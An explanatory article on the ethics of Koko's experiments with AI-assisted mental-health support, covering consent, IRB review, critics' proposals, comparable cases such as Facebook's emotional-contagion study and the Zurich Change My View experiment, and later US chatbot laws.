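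People first saw Koko's privacy policy and terms of service, which said that Koko might use their data for research. The chatbot then asked what they were struggling with. If the answer suggested a crisis, Koko randomly assigned them either to receive a crisis hotline number or to complete a one-minute online exercise. In the exercise, they answered questions about triggers, ways of coping and people they could talk to, saw a cat GIF, and finally received a safety plan to save as a screenshot. The plan also included hotline details, so both groups received them.

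Ten minutes later, people who had done the exercise reported a larger fall in hopelessness than those who had received only the hotline number. They were also more than twice as likely to report using the resources Koko had given them. These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported and cover a very short period. The two groups also received different resources, so the second result does not establish that the exercise led more people to call a hotline.

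This study was much more clearly human-subjects research than the GPT-3 test. Koko randomly assigned people to an intervention, collected their answers, and contributed the results to a journal article about how platforms should respond to users in crisis. All the participants were adults, which removes one obstacle to exemption, but an IRB might well have hesitated to call an unproven exercise for suicidal people benign.

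Stony Brook nevertheless determined that its part was "not human subjects research". Jessica Schleider, a psychologist there and a co-author, explained that the university did not recruit participants, interact with them or collect data. Koko's staff had designed the study, and her team "strictly analyzed the de-identified data" from what she called Koko's pre-planned internal evaluation. This is a reasonable account of the university's obligations, but the determination covered only Stony Brook's part and left nobody to review what Koko did to the participants. Meyer cites a similar division of labour in the Facebook experiment on emotional contagion, in which the company altered users' news feeds and Cornell University researchers worked with it on the study.

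Arthur Caplan, the bioethicist who had also criticized the GPT-3 test, called the study "completely, horribly unethical" because it tried an unproven intervention on people who might be suicidal. His objection has force, but both groups received a hotline number, which is what platforms normally offer. The added danger came from the exercise that only one group received, which might have upset people or delayed a call for help. Independent reviewers could have asked how Koko would detect this and when it would stop the study.

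Eric Perakslis, chief science and digital officer at the Duke Clinical Research Institute, asked what had happened to participants after the ten-minute follow-up, including whether any had killed themselves. He said the study did not protect people from interactions that made them feel worse. Morris replied that Koko had monitored longer-term effects, and that the usual practice of showing a hotline number involved no follow-up. Perakslis also doubted that the data were anonymous, because Koko had asked for demographic information. Participants gave their age, gender identity and sexual identity. Those details alone would seldom identify a stranger, but combining them with other data makes identification easier, and a leak could be serious for someone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

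Morris defended the consent process by saying that asking people for additional consent at that moment would "churn out a ton of people" and block their access to help. He noted that IRBs often excuse researchers from obtaining consent when it would be impractical or unethical. The Common Rule allows this, but the IRB must decide whether to grant the waiver, and Stony Brook's finding meant that the question never arose. Koko could also have reduced the risk of blocking access by showing everyone the hotline number first and then asking whether they wanted to take part in a study, so that anyone who left at that point would already have had the standard help. Some people would have declined, leaving a smaller and perhaps less representative sample. When an interviewer asked whether the participants had meaningfully consented, Morris declined to say, and on whether the experiment had been transparent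 to them, he said he needed more time to think.

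## Calls for outside oversight and what came of them

The Common Rule probably did not bind Koko, so the calls for outside oversight were mostly about what the company should have done voluntarily. In *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users*, NBC News's report on the test, Alex John London argued that organizations should undergo IRB review even when no law requires it, because review reduces risk. London directs the Center for Ethics and Policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Other critics made more specific demands, which would have changed the October 2022 test in different ways.

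### What the proposals would have changed

London asked how Koko had kept people in acute psychological crisis out of the test. Morris answered that Koko always directed users at higher risk to crisis lines and other resources, and that it closely monitored the responses while the feature was live. An IRB would have asked for more detail. Directing people to a hotline does not necessarily exclude them from an experiment, since they could still receive a GPT-3 draft. Helpers were also sending thousands of assisted messages a day, and Morris did not say who read them or what would have made Koko stop the test.

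A committee might also have asked Koko to start with a smaller trial. In January 2023, Morris said the service was helping about 1,000 people a day. If usage was similar in October, 4,000 recipients in a few days would have been most of the people who came to Koko for help in that time.

The IRB-approved PeerPen study of AI-assisted peer support suggests what precautions a committee might expect. Before anyone used the tool, Kim and colleagues ran its models on a range of posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts, and checked the output for harmful, offensive or misleading text. They warned participants about the subject matter, let them skip any task or withdraw, and debriefed them afterwards. These precautions were easier to take with 15 participants and an interviewer on hand than they would have been on Koko, but Koko could have run the same checks on old posts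 however many users it had.

Arthur Caplan, the New York University bioethicist, called for clear consent and an independent committee to ensure that users were told of any conflicts of interest. Koko had a possible conflict, since Grohol listed Fraser Kelton of OpenAI among its advisers. There is no public evidence that Kelton or OpenAI influenced the test, and Morris's verdict on GPT-3 did not promote it. Disclosing the connection would have taken one sentence and helped people judge Koko's claims, but it would not have made the messages any safer.

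Emily Bender's proposals would have had more effect on the design. She told Vice that any such experiment needs a clear research question and an ethics review before launch. Morris had tweeted that Koko wanted to see whether GPT-3 would make its helpers more effective, without specifying at what. If Koko wanted recipients to feel less hopeless, it needed to measure hopelessness. If the aim was faster replies, a reviewer could have asked whether they were worth the risk.

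Bender and Elizabeth Marquis, the user-experience researcher, also wanted people with experience of mental illness, community advocates and mental health experts to help develop such tools. These groups could have tested the wording of Koko's label before launch. Several members of the PeerPen team had experienced mental health problems and taken part in online support communities. This is one way to bring in that knowledge, but it doesn't replace asking the teenagers who use a particular service.

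Bender's question about who is accountable for a harmful suggestion is harder to answer, because OpenAI supplied the model, Koko added it to the service, and the helper sent the reply. Leslie Wolf, a law professor at Georgia State University, warned in the NBC News report that biased or careless AI text could make people in mental pain feel worse if nobody reviewed it. On Koko, the helper was responsible for that review. Ethics review normally requires a named investigator whom participants can contact, though it would not have settled who was legally liable. In the TalkLife trial, Sharma and colleagues' consent form gave an email address for concerns and the study's IRB number, and told participants that TalkLife was not responsible for the study's risks. A recipient who got a bad reply on Koko saw only an anonymous helper and the name of a bot.

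John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist, told Gizmodo that digital mental health companies often ignore academic standards for sharing data, and that their failed experiments tend to go unpublished. Sharing data would not have protected any of the 4,000 recipients, but other services could have learned from the average ratings, the number of drafts that helpers edited and any reports of harm. The absence of data from the GPT-3 test is more conspicuous because Koko publishes more than Torous's description suggests. Its partner Closegap, which works with schools, counts more than nine peer-reviewed papers that analyse Koko's platform, including three randomized trials.

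### Koko's promised reforms

Koko responded within days that its clinical advisory board was meeting to discuss guidelines for future work, "specifically regarding IRB approval". After NBC News published its report, Morris said by email that Koko was looking at ways to set up a third-party IRB process for product changes. He said he wanted to go beyond the industry standard and show other nonprofits what was possible. Koko did not commit to a particular reform in either statement, but a third-party process was practical, since independent IRBs already review studies for a fee.

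The existing board was not doing this job. In *ChatGPT used by mental health tech app in AI experiment with users*, a fuller version of the NBC News report, Morris acknowledged that the board had no formal process for approving experiments. Board member Stephen Schueller, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thought it unrealistic for the board to review every feature that Koko's product team wanted to try. He did not say whether Koko had made a mistake. He is right that a board of busy clinicians can't approve every change of wording, but Koko could have sent it only the changes that put a new kind of content in front of distressed people, which would have included GPT-3 but not the platform's colours.

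Morris argued that using AI should not automatically trigger IRB-level scrutiny, because that would hold back the search for ways to help more people. He also said that online help services have long let staff paste in prepared answers. That comparison is limited because a service can vet a prepared answer once, before anyone receives it, whereas GPT-3 wrote a new one for each post.

Koko does not appear to have published any guidelines from the board's discussions or announced a third-party IRB. As the closest thing to a follow-up, *Opening a door to mental-health help online* (Shay, 2026), a short alumni profile in MIT Technology Review, mentions that Koko has the input of "an external ethics advisory board". This board may have grown out of the 2023 discussions, but Shay does not say when Koko formed it or whether it reviews experiments before they start. An advisory board also usually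 lacks an IRB's power to stop a study.

Morris didn't mention an IRB or an ethics board in his October 2025 interview with Kantor, but he said that Koko works closely with universities, which are better placed to follow people up over several weeks. Universities have their own IRBs, but the crisis-resources study showed that a university may review only its part of the work. Morris also described a trial of about 8,000 people in which a short Koko exercise did better than the other interventions on 10 of 12 measures, and said that Koko was starting partnerships with makers of language models and companion chatbots. The partnerships would direct struggling users to outside help. They also give Koko new groups of vulnerable people on whom to test product changes, so it still matters who reviews those changes.

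### The A/B illusion

*Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, a 2015 law review article by the research-ethics scholar Michelle Meyer, offers a serious argument that the critics had their priorities backwards. In an A/B test, an organization gives some people option A and others option B, then compares the results. Meyer argued that people often object to such a test even when they would accept the organization imposing A or B on everyone without knowing which works better. She called this the A/B illusion.

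In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported evidence from 16 studies with 5,873 participants that people can object to a randomized comparison of two plans even when they accept either one. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges or on a poster. Participants mostly accepted either plan, but many disapproved of assigning patients at random to see which plan prevented more infections. If regulators share this reaction, rules that apply only to activities labeled "research" will burden only the organizations that measure the effects of what they do.

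Koko could have switched on GPT-3 for every helper permanently, without comparing results or telling anyone. Recipients would have received the same kind of drafts for much longer, and there would have been no "systematic investigation" for an IRB to examine. Instead, Morris announced the results because, he told Gizmodo, he wanted to be transparent. His thread drew more than 8 million views and a great deal of anger. Another company might conclude that keeping quiet is safer, which would worsen the secrecy that Torous complained about.

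But Meyer's argument applies when both options are acceptable on their own, and many of Koko's critics objected to one of them. They thought it wrong to give people in distress AI-written support without telling them clearly, and would presumably have objected to a permanent feature too. *Critical Condition*, by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn (2019), also challenged the idea that the illusion exists, finding that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. If so, the anger at Koko can be explained without a special aversion to experiments.

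The argument also depends on the experiment producing useful knowledge. Outsiders learned little about whether GPT-3 helped because of the gaps in Koko's data. Koko doesn't seem to have relied on the measurements either. The ratings favoured the assisted messages, but Koko withdrew the feature because, Morris said, it "felt kind of sterile".

Meyer's point is therefore a defense against the complaint that Koko compared two kinds of message, but not against the complaint about disclosure. It is also a good reason to base review on the risk to users, whether or not anyone calls the activity research. Morris's idea of a third-party IRB for product changes would have done this, because it would have covered a permanent launch as well as a test.

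### Whether a review committee would have been enough

The best-known precedent for the dispute is Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion. For a week in 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of about 689,000 users, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite, though the effects were tiny. When Facebook and its academic partners published the results in 2014, the public reaction was much like the one Koko would face.

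Facebook apologized and overhauled its internal review process, but said its terms of service should have alerted people that such experiments were possible. Morris made a similar argument about Koko's terms. Congress did not extend federal oversight to all experiments on people after the Facebook controversy, so the main reform was a process that Facebook designed and ran itself. Outsiders had little way to tell how often that process stopped an experiment. The third-party IRB that Koko proposed was better in principle because its reviewers would not have worked for the organization whose product they were judging.

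Independent review can still fail, as it did with the covert experiment on the forum Change My View. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Unlike Koko, they had gone to an ethics committee first. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply with the platform's rules. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, but the committee's advice was not binding and the researchers went ahead.

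The moderators also complained that the researchers had changed the study after the review, moving from general arguments to ones tailored to each user's likely age, gender and politics, apparently without going back to the committee. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. Koko made a similar point about its helpers, but human checking did not answer the complaint in either case that people had not agreed to take part. After the controversy, the university said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

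The consultation Bender demanded might have helped more in Zurich than another committee review, because the moderators could have told the researchers immediately that the plan broke their rules. For Koko, the effect of a review would have depended largely on the reviewers' powers. An IRB working under the Common Rule can reject a study or require changes, but one that Koko hired voluntarily would have had that authority only if Koko agreed to obey it. It might also have decided that the test was exempt or wasn't research, and not required better notice.

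### Later laws and professional guidance

US states have since passed many laws on chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts almost 100 bills introduced in more than 30 states during 2026, and says 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. JCOTS attributes this activity to growing chatbot use and to harms such as emotional dependence, delusional thinking and suicide.

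Four laws from 2025 come closest to Koko's field. As enacted, none of them clearly covers a peer's message that AI drafted:

| Law | Main requirement | A peer's message drafted by AI | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with limits on their use of AI | Probably exempt as peer support | No review requirement |
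| Nevada, AB 406 | AI providers may not offer, or claim to offer, professional mental health care through AI | Probably not covered if the service offers only encouragement | No review requirement |
| Utah, HB 452 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | Probably not covered, since the user converses with a person | A possible legal defence for suppliers that test for safety and meet other conditions |
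| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for suicidal users, and disclose that they are AI if people could be misled | Probably not covered | Annual reports from July 2027, but no advance review |

These laws are mostly written for software that talks directly to the person who needs help, not software that drafts replies for a human helper. The Illinois exemption covers people with lived experience who offer encouragement and guidance without clinical intervention, which describes most of Koko's helpers well. A court might still have to decide whether a reply drafted by software counts as peer support if the peer only pressed a button.

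An earlier California law, AB 3030, covers something closer to what Koko did. Since January 2025, it has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to attach a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law would not have applied to Koko, which is not a clinic. Under the same rule, though, Koko's messages would have needed a clear AI label, because its helpers were not licensed.

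All of these laws regulate products or professional services. A company that complies with them can still compare two versions of a chatbot on its users without asking them to consent to an experiment or sending the plan to an independent committee. Utah's defence gives suppliers a reason to test for safety before release, which would have been useful at Koko, but suppliers organize that testing themselves.

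Federal agencies have moved more slowly. In 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told NBC News that some digital therapy apps might count as medical devices, but it would not comment on Koko. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children, and that November an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. Neither step extended the Common Rule to privately funded research. The White House has issued an executive order discouraging states from passing onerous AI laws. JCOTS notes that the order has an exemption for child safety, which several states used to justify rules for minors.

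In November 2025, the American Psychological Association published a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps. The association warned people not to substitute these tools for a qualified professional and called for more rigorous research, including randomized trials. The advisory is not binding and concerns tools that people use directly, but its call for trials fits Meyer's view that untested products are themselves dangerous.

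JCOTS doubts that companies will fix these problems voluntarily. It found that social media companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective, and that commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing and incident reporting. Its recommendations to Virginia's legislators include mandatory transparency and consultation with affected communities, much as Torous and Bender had proposed for mental health experiments. It also recommends regulating design features regardless of how a chatbot is marketed, since people seek emotional support from general-purpose chatbots too. Even such a law would need an explicit provision to cover AI that drafts messages sent under a person's name.
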